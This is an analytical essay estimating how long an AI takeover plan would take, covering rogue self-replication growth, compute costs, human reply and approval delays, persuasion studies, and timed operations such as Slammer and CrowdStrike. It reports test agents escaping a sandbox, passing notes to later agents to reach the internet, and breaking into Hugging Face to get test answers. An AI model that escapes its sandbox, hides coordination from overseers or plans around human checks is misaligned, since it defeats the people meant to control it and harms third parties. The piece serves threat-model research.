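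Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) gives dates for the growth. It is an alternative to *AI 2027*, a well-known story about the near future of AI. In this scenario, a model that can spread on its own exists by early 2026. The first wave of copies starts about six months later, when someone publishes a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. There are about 100,000 copies by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. Growth slows as bottlenecks make further increases difficult.

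The story doesn't say how long a copy takes to open an account, earn its first money or rent its first machine. In early 2027, governments make cloud providers check their customers' identities thoroughly, and the story gives no duration for those checks either.

A simple calculation shows what the first dates require. Suppose each copy earns k times its own rent, and its customers pay after a delay of d days. The income from one round then rents k times as many machines for the next, so a group that starts with n copies has

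n × k^(t/d)

copies after t days. With k = 2 and payment after 30 days, a single copy becomes 100,000 after about 500 days. With payment after seven days, it takes 116.

| Copies at the start | Paid after 7 days | Paid after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 days | 498 days |
| 1,000 | 47 days | 199 days |

Ånestrand allows roughly 150 days, which is feasible with weekly payment, or with monthly payment if the wave starts with about 3,000 copies. However, the scenario assumes that people launch many of the copies and give them starting funds. Thinking speed matters little as long as k stays the same, because d is the time customers take to pay.

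The formula also assumes that machines are always available at the same price, which becomes doubtful as the numbers grow. If each copy used one B300 at $7.19 an hour, its rent would be about $5,200 a month, and it would have to earn twice that. A hundred thousand copies would have to earn more than a billion dollars a month between them. (A large model may need several GPUs, but one set of GPUs can serve many copies at once, so the rent per copy could be higher or lower.)

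The world has enough chips for such a population. At one GPU each, 100,000 copies would fill a data centre the size of Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 was the largest data centre in the world when it opened in 2024, with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped AI chips equal to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The scenario's doubtful assumptions are that the copies could earn that much within five months and that the chips' owners would have any to spare in that time.

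### Money, patience and efficiency

A rich buyer can shorten the wait by outbidding others. Google's contract with SpaceX shows that enough money can buy the use of 110,000 existing GPUs. SpaceX's customers can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews, so a large block of chips could go to a new customer within about three months. But outbidding others only secures chips that someone else would have used. Spending more increases the industry's total supply slowly. Mint's *Amazon AWS cloud capacity sold out through 2027* reports that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and still lacked memory chips, electricity and data-centre space. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not expect the memory shortage to end in 2027.

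Computing power for a small plan costs a modest amount. One server with eight B300s costs about $42,000 a month at the price quoted above, and 256 such servers cost about $10.7 million a month.

Waiting is a cheaper way to get more computing power, and an AI that expects no interference may be willing to do it. If supply grows steadily, a buyer with a constant share of it should have twice the computing power after nine months. But those nine months count toward the plan's minimum duration like any other fixed delay, and other developers' computing power also doubles in that time.

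Better software is the most promising way to avoid the wait, since it gets more work out of chips the AI already has. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from faster memory in newer chips rather than from software.

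If software efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year, an AI with fixed hardware would take about four years to do ten times as much work. AI systems that took over efficiency research might shorten this to months, as in the software explosions that Davidson models, but they would need chips for experiments. An AI on a developer's cluster has those chips, while an AI on a single server has eight GPUs for its experiments and everything else it does. Even a hundredfold gain in efficiency would leave it with the equivalent of 800 GPUs.

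## Waiting for people and organisations to act

Much of the wait for computing power comes from people, such as the staff who review a quota request or the customer who takes a month to pay. The same kind of delay occurs whenever a step needs someone else to read a message, approve a request, install a program, pay a bill or trust a newcomer. Even when people program with an agent, their own pauses fill 92.3 per cent of the session, according to Zhu and colleagues, though some users had left a session open for days.

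Suppose an agent emails an invoice to a company at 6 p.m. on Monday. The accountant opens it on Tuesday morning, checks it for five minutes and forwards it to a director, who approves it on Wednesday. The company pays its suppliers on Fridays at noon. The money leaves 90 hours after the agent sent the invoice, and people have worked on it for perhaps ten minutes. The rest of the time is waiting, either for someone to look at the invoice or for the next payment day.

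### How soon people answer

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, measured how quickly people reply to email. They had 16 billion messages to and from two million Yahoo Mail users who had agreed to such research. They measured reply times for 1.3 million pairs of users who had each sent the other at least five replies over several months. This excluded most advertising and automatic mail, but also mail between strangers.

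Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90 per cent within a day. The most common reply time was two minutes, but the mean was 1,157 minutes (more than 19 hours) because a few replies took much longer. If the fastest nine tenths took three hours on average, the slowest tenth must have averaged about a week.

People replied more slowly at night and at weekends. Replies from phones took a median of 28 minutes, compared with 62 from desktop computers. Replies to emails with attachments took 56 minutes, compared with 32 for emails without. A sender can therefore get a slightly faster reply by choosing when to write and leaving out attachments, but the best predictor of reply time was how long the recipient had usually taken in the past.

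An AI that writes to strangers should probably expect longer waits than these. The study's reply times cover only answered messages between people who already knew each other. Users answered about a quarter of their emails on days when they received few, and fewer than one in twenty on days when they received around 100, although much of the mail on those busier days was advertising. The data are also more than ten years old, and the typical reply may now be faster because more people read email on their phones.

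People can act within seconds of opening a message. Some of the best measurements come from phishing tests, in which companies send their staff harmless imitations of fraudulent messages that ask for a click or a password. The telecoms company Verizon collects such results for its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. In tests from 2023, people who fell for the message took a median of 21 seconds to click after opening it and another 28 seconds to enter their data, according to Verizon's *Summary of Findings* (2024). A fifth of users reported the message.

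Those tests measure time from when the person opens the email, so the figures exclude the time it spent unread. They also describe people who acted without much thought. Still, a decision takes 49 seconds while a typical email reply takes 47 minutes, which suggests that most of the wait for a simple answer passes before anyone starts on it.

### Weeks to install an update

Organisations are much slower than individuals, even when they have good reason to hurry. Security updates are a useful test because scanning software can record when each computer receives them. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers flaws that an American government agency lists publicly because attackers are known to use them. Organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. That median presumably covers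 only the completed repairs, since about three quarters of the flaws were still open.

These figures draw on more than a billion anonymous records that the security company Qualys contributed from four yearly rounds of the study, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Earlier results were no better. Verizon (2024) found that organisations took around 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws after updates became available. Fortra's *Verizon 2024 DBIR Reveals Record High Confirmed Data Breaches* (2024), quoting the full study, adds that patching hardly picked up before the thirtieth day and that about 8 per cent of the flaws were still open after a year.

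Installing an update on one computer usually takes minutes, but staff first have to find out which machines need it, check that it won't break other programs and agree on a time to restart systems that people are using. They also have other updates to install. The typical organisation had 16 flaws from the public list to fix in the latest data, up from 11 the year before, according to CISO Platform, a site for security managers. Even well-run programmes left 60 to 70 per cent of cases unfixed after a week.

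ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with passwords or access keys that had leaked into program code on GitHub. A plan that needs many organisations to adopt a new program would probably be delayed at least this long, because organisations have no urgent reason to install ordinary software. Programs that update themselves are an exception and can reach millions of devices within days. People trying to stop a plan face the same delays if they have to change software in thousands of organisations.

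Hiring takes weeks because its stages follow one another. Suppose a company advertises a job for two weeks and interviews candidates for two more, and the person it hires then has to give a month's notice. The new employee starts after about two months. An AI that ran the process could read every application in seconds and hold all the interviews on one day, but it would still wait more than six weeks for the advertisement and the notice period. If a freelancer could do the work, the AI could avoid most of that wait by hiring one who is available immediately.

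Large organisations often approve purchases at scheduled meetings, so a request that may need only ten minutes of discussion has to wait for the next one. If a committee meets once a month and a request arrives at a random time, the average wait is 15 days. For a board that meets every three months, it is about six and a half weeks. If the request needs approval from the committee and then the board, and nobody has coordinated their calendars, the average total wait is two months.

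The law sets minimum waiting times for some decisions. Under European Union rules, a public authority normally has to allow at least 30 days for electronic bids on a large contract. After it announces the winner, it has to wait at least ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can object. Companies planning a large merger in the United States generally have to notify the authorities and then wait 30 days. These periods are meant to give other people time to respond, so letting a fast applicant shorten them would defeat their purpose.

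### Any one of a thousand people

The wait also depends on whether a step needs a particular person or organisation, or whether any of many would do. An agent selling a program can take the first customer who answers, but an agent that needs a permit has to wait for the one office that issues it.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 48 hours. This means that a person who hasn't replied yet is equally likely to reply in the next hour however long the sender has already waited. The chance that one person is still silent after t hours is e^(−t/48). If n people decide independently, the chance that all of them are still silent is

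(e^(−t/48))ⁿ = e^(−nt/48)

The wait for the first of n replies is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 48/n hours. The first of 1,000 replies arrives after 2.9 minutes on average, but the wait for any particular person still averages 48 hours.

Some steps, such as signing a contract with several parties, need everyone to reply. The average wait for the last of n replies is 48 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) hours, which grows slowly as n increases.

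| People asked | Average wait for the first reply | Average wait for all replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| 10 | 4.8 hours | 5.9 days |
| 100 | 29 minutes | 10.4 days |
| 1,000 | 2.9 minutes | 15 days |

Phishing tests also show a gap between how quickly the first person and the typical person respond. Suzanne Widup of Verizon reported in 2015 that, in data covering 150,000 test messages, the first response came 82 seconds after the start of a campaign. According to Ground Labs, a data security company, 23 per cent of recipients opened the message, and only half of those did so within an hour. American Banker's *Data Thieves Get Lightning Fast* reports that in the next year's data the median time to the first click was three minutes and 45 seconds. The first response to a large mailing therefore seems to take minutes, though the exact time varies.

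Many people never reply, which is the simplest of several ways in which real replies differ from the model. If only 50 of the 1,000 people would ever reply, the first reply takes 58 minutes on average instead of three. If the plan needs an answer from a named person who is among the other 950, that answer never comes and the AI has to find another way.

Reply times are also much more uneven than an exponential distribution allows. Kooti's team measured a mean of 1,157 minutes, for which the model predicts a median of 802 minutes, but the real median was 47. Most people answer sooner than the model predicts, and a few take far longer. In the model, the average remaining wait after two days of silence is still 48 hours, the same as when the message arrived. In real correspondence, someone who hasn't answered after a day is already among the slowest tenth and may well take another week.

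The most serious problem is that people don't check their messages at independent times. They sleep at the same time, take the same holidays and use the same few email providers, whose filters may stop a message for all of them at once. If 1,000 people in one city read work email only from nine to five on weekdays, a message sent to them at 6 p.m. on Friday gets no answer for 63 hours, and sending it to a million such people would not shorten the wait.

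Someone who keeps these hours is away for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. Even if they answer immediately when at work, a message that arrives at a random time waits 15 hours on average. An AI can reduce this wait by writing to people in other time zones, which works well from Monday to Friday. But in winter, 48 hours still pass between 5 p.m. on Friday in California and 9 a.m. on Monday in Singapore. The gap is shorter if some of the people live in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where Sunday is a working day. The Yahoo data show that many people also read their messages at weekends, though more slowly.

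The wait for a first reply also has a lower limit. With 100,000 people, the formula gives 1.7 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read the question.

Waiting for other people might add only minutes or hours to a plan if anybody could perform its steps, but waiting for ten particular people in turn, at 48 hours each, takes 20 days. Ambitious plans probably include some steps that depend on particular people or organisations, since only one organisation controls a given power grid, army or central bank.

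### Trust takes longest

People give small amounts of trust quickly. A shop sells to a stranger within seconds because the bank guarantees the payment. People take much longer to give someone lasting control over something valuable, and they usually want to see how that person behaves first. They can only gather this evidence as fast as events occur. If a supplier delivers once a month, a record of twelve deliveries takes a year to build, however good each one is. Anthropic raises a new customer's limits as the account builds up a history, which works the same way on a smaller scale.

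Someone abused such trust in the case of XZ Utils, a widely used set of file-compression programs that a volunteer maintained in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists the main events with their dates, from a newcomer's first contribution to the disclosure in March 2024 that the same contributor had added harmful code.

| Event | Date | Days since the first contribution |
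|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 29 October 2021 | 0 |
| First accepted change in the contributor's name | 7 February 2022 | 101 |
| Evidence of the right to change the code directly | 30 December 2022 | 427 |
| First release by the contributor | 18 March 2023 | 505 |
| Harmful change | 23 February 2024 | 847 |
| Public disclosure | 29 March 2024 | 882 |

The contributor waited 14 months for direct access to the code and almost 14 more before using that access to cause harm. The disclosure came five weeks later. Faster programming would have saved little of this time, because the maintainer still had to read the contributions and decide how much to trust the contributor.

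One case can't establish how long it must take to earn trust. The contributor may have been in no hurry, particularly in the second period, and a project with more maintainers might have decided sooner or refused. An AI could also try to earn trust in many places at once, and, as with first replies, some would probably grant it earlier than others. But each would still want to see a track record, so the fastest might take months where the average takes a year.

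An AI may not have to spend time earning trust, however, because companies already give AI systems from well-known developers access to their files and programs, relying on the developer's reputation. If an AI already has the access a plan requires, this delay is zero. The XZ dates are a better guide for an AI that lacks a well-known developer's backing or needs more authority than its users have given it.

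### What better persuasion can shorten

If the delay comes mainly from waiting for people, an AI that is very good at persuading them might remove much of it. There is now strong evidence for this ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

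The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

A higher chance of agreement shortens a plan that has to ask people one at a time until someone agrees. Among participants who opposed a statement at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34 per cent after talking to a human. If each request takes two days and has a 30 per cent chance of a yes, the plan needs 3.3 requests on average, or 6.7 days. At 48 per cent, it needs 4.2 days. Even with perfect persuasion it would take two days, and only a quicker answer could reduce that. If the plan can ask everyone at once, a better chance of agreement saves much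 less time.

A good persuader may also need fewer exchanges. Email conversations in the Yahoo data studied by Kooti and colleagues averaged 3.76 messages. If a negotiation takes four exchanges with a two-day wait in each, it lasts eight days. An AI that foresaw every question and answered them all in its first message could finish in two, just as a programmer can save time by thinking harder before each test. But that message would probably be longer, and people in the Yahoo data took longer to answer longer messages, at least up to about 200 words. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments wrote 294 words per reply.

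Speed was part of the AIs' advantage over the debaters. The AIs answered in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg's team made an AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. In a live chat, a fast writer can present more facts before the other person leaves. In an email exchange with 47 minutes between messages, saving 95 seconds shortens each wait by about 3 per cent, so the AI's only remaining advantage is that it writes longer messages.

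Even a live chat takes at least as long as the person needs to read and reply. The conversations on political opinions had a median of six rounds and lasted 14 minutes, averaged over human and AI persuaders. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs seven minutes just to read six replies of 294 words each.

The experiments could not test whether persuasion makes people look at their messages sooner, because the participants had all signed up for a study and were already at their screens. Hackenburg and colleagues name getting people's attention as a barrier outside the laboratory. An AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to convince, and few people will give a stranger 14 minutes of attention. An argument has no effect until somebody reads it. A phone call may get attention sooner than an email, but not from someone who is asleep or doesn't answer unknown numbers.

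Persuasion can sometimes reduce the delays caused by meetings. A chairman who believes that a matter is urgent can call an extra meeting, and a manager can approve a purchase without waiting for the committee if the organisation's rules allow it. But where the rules leave nobody any discretion, even a civil servant who fully agrees with a bidder has to let the ten days for objections run out.

Persuasion also seems a poor substitute for trust built over years. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect on a new donation after four and a half months. An AI that needed somebody's cooperation for a year would have to keep convincing that person through further conversations, though it could do other work at the same time.

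Organisations could shorten these waits far more by letting software answer for them. In its latest data, Verizon found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Most of them presumably still decide for themselves when to reply. If they let an AI assistant answer routine requests, the 47 minutes could shrink to seconds, even at night and at weekends. Organisations will probably hand over refunds and appointments well before the decisions an ambitious plan would depend on.

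## How long real digital operations have taken

Researchers measured the delays described in earlier sections separately, so adding them up could count some waits twice and miss others. Operations with a known start and end provide a check on the total. The recorded ones lasted between ten minutes and about twelve days, and programs that could not reason carried out the fastest ones.

### One step on many machines

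A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At the initial rate, one copy would become a thousand in 85 seconds and a million in less than three minutes. Growth slowed because the copies picked addresses at random and more and more of the vulnerable machines were already infected.

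The same team's peer-reviewed article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), concludes that the worm spread too quickly for people to respond effectively. The worm started spreading at 12:30 a.m. New York time. Even during office hours, emailing someone to disconnect a server would have been too slow, since the typical reply in the Yahoo data took 47 minutes.

An accident in 2024 reached far more machines. The security company CrowdStrike makes a protection program that updates itself over the internet. On 19 July, the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Converge Digest's *CrowdStrike cites errors with its QA process* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts, by the count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors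 that led to mass IT outage*, or an average of about 100,000 computers a minute.

Repairs took much longer. Many computers were working again within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until the evening of 29 July for about 99 per cent of the affected program's installations to come back online. That was nearly 11 days after the release, or 200 times as long as the faulty update had been available. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

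Neither Slammer nor the CrowdStrike update had to wait for anyone's consent. The worm's targets were already connected to the internet and had the flaw. CrowdStrike's customers had installed its program long before and allowed it to update itself. By contrast, the typical organisation takes 43 days to fix a known security flaw. An operation that can skip such waits is limited by the speed of networks and processors.

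Both cases also consisted of a single step, which many machines carried out at nearly the same time, so the critical path was very short. A more intelligent worm would have spread faster only if it had chosen its addresses better, because no thinking remained to be done once the program was released. Slammer did no harm beyond the traffic it generated. A takeover plan would have needed a second step, which would probably have depended on the results of the first.

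### Twenty hours of human work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network to measure how well models handle long chains of dependent steps. AISI says the network has about 20 computers in four sections. The task takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the task, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version also finished a second, harder network in three of ten attempts.

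The posts give the length of these runs in tokens, with a limit of 100 million, but not in hours. How long a run could last under that limit depends heavily on how tokens are counted. In a typical round of the programming sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the model worked with about 120,000 tokens, of which only about 1,100 were new. If the limit counts the whole context in every round, it allows about 830 rounds. At the pace of those sessions, about 14 seconds per round including tools, the run would last a little over three hours. If the limit counts each token only once, it allows about 92,000 rounds, which would take 15 days at the same pace.

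So the AI might have been six times faster than the expert or eighteen times slower. Successful runs could also have stopped well before the limit. The expert's 20 hours are an estimate too, and they are hours of work, equal to two and a half working days.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here is the time a human expert would take, so the measure doesn't show how long a model takes. A model that moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks has become more capable, but it may finish the longer task in 20 minutes or in two days.

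Failed attempts add to the duration only if they happen one after another. At a success rate of 30 per cent, an AI needs 3.3 attempts on average, and at 60 per cent it needs 1.7. If ten copies started together and their failures were independent, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one success at the lower rate, and the operation would end when the first copy succeeded. This works in a simulation, where every copy gets a fresh network, but a real organisation has only one network, which changes after the first attempt.

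The simulation also leaves out most of the delays described in the last two sections. Each run begins with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. No step has to wait for a person who is asleep. For these reasons, AISI warns that the results can't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The results are equally limited as evidence of how long such an attack would take.

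### A campaign with people in the loop

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group, which it said was backed by the Chinese state, had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The AI did as much as 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

People still chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated that they had to intervene at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The AI made several requests per second, but that speed would not shorten the wait for a person's decision. If each decision took 47 minutes, like the typical email reply, six would add 4.7 hours. If each question came up just after the person in charge had gone home at five, and waited until nine the next morning, six would add four days.

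If the 10 per cent of work left to people also took 10 per cent of the time in an all-human campaign, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from AI to tenfold. But their share of the time may be smaller, because approving a step is usually much quicker than carrying it out. The main delay is then the wait for someone to look at the request, which the group could have shortened by keeping a person on duty.

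Removing people removes these pauses entirely. The next case shows what happened when nobody had to approve anything.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July and lists the main events by the minute, which makes this the most precisely timed operation by AI agents so far.

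| From | To | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet in July (8 July, 00:06 UTC) | First internal data from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | 3 days 5 hours |
| First internal data from Hugging Face | Last action in Hugging Face's record (13 July, 14:14) | 2 days 10 hours |
| Last action in Hugging Face's record | Alert at OpenAI (19 July, 12:03) | 5 days 22 hours |
| Alert at OpenAI | OpenAI starts to stop the test runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

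Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to the final one at 14:14 on 13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the campaign at about four and a half days, of which the agents spent two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. He notes that the company corrected the duration after first publishing its timeline.

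Some parts of the attack went much faster than the whole. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents got from a single program on one machine to control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. At one point, they finished preparing something to send to Hugging Face at 03:12, sent it at 04:35 and had their result at 04:38. The timeline does not include a reason for the 83-minute delay before sending.

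File size also doesn't explain how long a file took to arrive. The agents copied 731 megabytes of data to a rented environment and, a few hours later, to the environment they were working in. A one-gigabit-per-second line could transmit that much in about six seconds.

The 17,600 actions averaged one every 22 seconds over the whole period, which is slow for a group of agents. At six seconds per action, roughly the median pace in Zhu's logs, a single coding agent would finish 17,600 actions in about 29 hours. Hugging Face recovered only part of the record, which may explain some of the difference. The agents may also have reasoned at length before many actions or worked on other things, since their official task was still the test.

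Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. A more capable model might have skipped many of them. How much time that would have saved depends on whether the failures delayed the attempts that worked or happened in parallel with them.

The list of events records when things happened but not what the agents were doing in between, so it is hard to say how much time faster thinking would have saved. If programs outside the model took 60 per cent of the time, as in everyday programming, instant thinking would have cut the four and a half days to 2.7. If they took only 1 per cent, as for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the total would have fallen to about an hour.

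### Who was waiting for whom

The agents never had to wait for a person to agree to anything. The people trying to stop them did most of the waiting.

A monitoring program first reported unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents in a test of the same kind. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic overloaded an internal service on 4 July, and OpenAI took the service offline the next day, eight days after the first alert. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, so the interruption had delayed them by about three days.

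The break-in at Hugging Face happened on a weekend. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other improvements, an alarm that reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

AI shortened the defenders' thinking time too. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the record of the attack and says they did in hours what usually takes days. But a policy delay slowed the work at first. The safety filters on the commercial AI models it tried blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the company had to switch to a model on its own computers.

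Some of these durations also depend on when people responded. Slammer slowed down when it ran out of vulnerable machines, but CrowdStrike withdrew its update, and Hugging Face's staff ended the intrusion there. The agents in that intrusion were therefore able to continue for four and a half days, which may be more or less time than they needed. They already had the 731 megabytes of test data on 12 July and kept going for most of another day.

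### Comparisons with human intruders

Intrusions by people seem to take longer, but the evidence is poor. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber skills, states in *Introducing SOLVE+* that an operation can take an expert "weeks or months of guided effort", but gives no measurements. AISI gives a wider range, from many hours to weeks. At the slow end, the XZ Utils contributor made the harmful change more than two years after their first contribution.

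The security company Sysdig timed one intrusion by an AI agent at less than an hour, AI CERTs reports. That time covers only what happened after the agent got in, whereas Irregular's "weeks or months" covers an entire operation, so comparing the two doesn't show that AI is hundreds of times faster. A human intruder might also finish the part after entry in an afternoon.

Most figures on how long cyberattacks take come from companies that sell security products or tests. Their data are valuable because they see many incidents that outsiders never hear about. But their cases come from their own customers and investigations, and alarming speeds help them sell protection. They also measure from different starting points, such as the first access or the first alert, which can be weeks apart.

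As a rough comparison, a person who took two minutes over each of the 17,600 actions in the July intrusion would need 587 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. The agents were more than 20 times faster than that in calendar time, but a person would probably have tried fewer things that failed. An expert who needed a tenth as many actions would finish in about seven working days, and a team of three experts in two and a half. Such a team could be at least as fast as the agents, even though each of the agents' actions took seconds.

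### Before the clock started

All of these durations begin late. Writing, testing and gaining access usually happen before anyone is watching, so investigators can rarely time them.

| Operation | Timed part | Known earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 10 minutes | The fix for the flaw had been public for about six months |
| CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | The company relied on tests from March, four months earlier |
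| Hugging Face intrusion | 4.5 days | Agents first tried to get around the limits on their access on 8 May, 62 days earlier |

Slammer appeared six months after the fix was published, so its author worked from that fix for at most six months and may have needed only a weekend. CrowdStrike's preparation is better documented. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* describes how the company tested a template in March, released several updates based on it without trouble, and then relied on those tests in July. CrowdStrike had taken years to win enough customers to reach 8 million computers.

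The agents' timeline is the hardest to measure. In May, agents in other training runs began leaving one another notes on an internal service, and on 26 May some of them used it to reach the internet. OpenAI started training a new model on 11 June, according to Willison, and that model could read what earlier ones had left behind. Although no single agent pursued a plan from May to July, the later agents had trained in an environment where such notes existed, and they found a new way to exchange them within a day of the restart. Reaching this point from nothing could reasonably be said to have taken either four and a half days or nine weeks.

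The period that investigators choose to study also affects how long an operation appears to take. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. Many of the key events happened on those days, so the choice is understandable, but it means the most careful outside study covers only the fast part.

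People also remember fast cases better than slow ones. Slammer is famous because it took ten minutes. Hundreds of worms that spread over weeks, or failed to spread, attract little interest, and a slow enough intrusion may never be discovered. Suppose ten operations take an hour each and ninety take a month, but people hear about all of the fast ones and only a tenth of the slow ones. The public record would then contain ten fast operations and nine slow ones, and a typical operation would seem to take an hour.

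None of these operations was a takeover, and none needed all the steps of one. Slammer and the CrowdStrike update each did one thing once. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI had paid for their training and ran them on its own computers, so they didn't have to rent any. They also didn't have to persuade an official, wait for a payment or earn anyone's trust. A plan that combined a ten-minute step like Slammer's with one bank transfer sent on a Friday evening would take a little over two days, almost all of it spent waiting for the transfer.

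## A worked example: the duration of a whole plan at different thinking speeds

Nobody knows which steps a takeover plan would contain, so a calculation of its total duration must start from a made-up plan. Similar calculations are rare even for ordinary technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state how many AIs work on it and how fast they run, and estimate how long the work would take. The newsletter gives only one public example, Damon Binder's study of how fast an economy with plenty of robot labour could expand its solar power.

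The plan below has six steps. All of its durations are invented numbers.

| Step | Thinking at human speed | Fixed time | Starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research | 400 hours | 10 hours | – |
| B: obtain computing power | 40 hours | 120 hours | A |
| C: write and test software | 600 hours | 100 hours | A |
| D: fine-tune a model | 50 hours | 72 hours | B |
| E: obtain a reply from a named organisation | 30 hours | 240 hours | C |
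| F: release the software and wait for installation | 20 hours | 48 hours | D and E |

Each step takes its thinking time divided by the speedup factor s, plus its fixed time. Two chains of steps lead from A to F, and F can't start until D and E have both finished. Chain A-B-D-F takes 510/s + 250 hours and chain A-C-E-F takes 1,050/s + 398 hours. The second chain is longer at every speed, so it is the critical path.

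| Speedup factor (s) | A-B-D-F | A-C-E-F (whole plan) | Fixed share of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 hours | 1,448 hours | 27% |
| 10 | 301 hours | 503 hours | 79% |
| 100 | 255 hours | 408.5 hours | 97% |
| Instant thinking | 250 hours | 398 hours | 100% |

The plan takes 60 days at human speed and 17 days at s = 100. It can never take less than 398 hours, so by Amdahl's law the greatest possible speedup is 3.6 times. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed saves 945 hours and the second saves 94.5. (The first row assumes a human who never sleeps. One person working 40 hours a week would need half a year for the thinking alone.)

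At s = 100, the research is finished after 14 hours and the software after 120. The fine-tuned model is ready at hour 207 but sits unused for 153 hours, until the organisation replies at hour 360.

The thinking times are as uncertain as the fixed times, but at high speeds they matter much less. If every step needed twice as much thinking, the plan would take 419 hours instead of 408.5 at s = 100, and 608 hours instead of 503 at s = 10.

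### Cutting the longest wait

The organisation's reply is the longest wait in the plan. If a reply from any of many organisations would do, the first comes much sooner, as the calculation for a thousand people showed, and E's fixed time might fall from 240 hours to 2. Chain A-C-E-F then takes 170.5 hours at s = 100. The whole plan still takes 255 hours because A-B-D-F is now the critical path, so removing 238 hours of waiting shortens the plan by only 153 hours.

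After that, E can last up to 86 hours without changing the total. In the Yahoo data, Kooti and colleagues found that half of all email threads ended within three and a half hours and that the average thread lasted 53 hours. Both durations are under the 86-hour limit.

Which chain is critical now depends on how fast the AI thinks. At s = 6, both chains take 335 hours. Writing the software takes longer at lower speeds, and getting and using the hardware takes longer at higher speeds. Two people who disagree about the bottleneck in a plan like this may be assuming different speeds.

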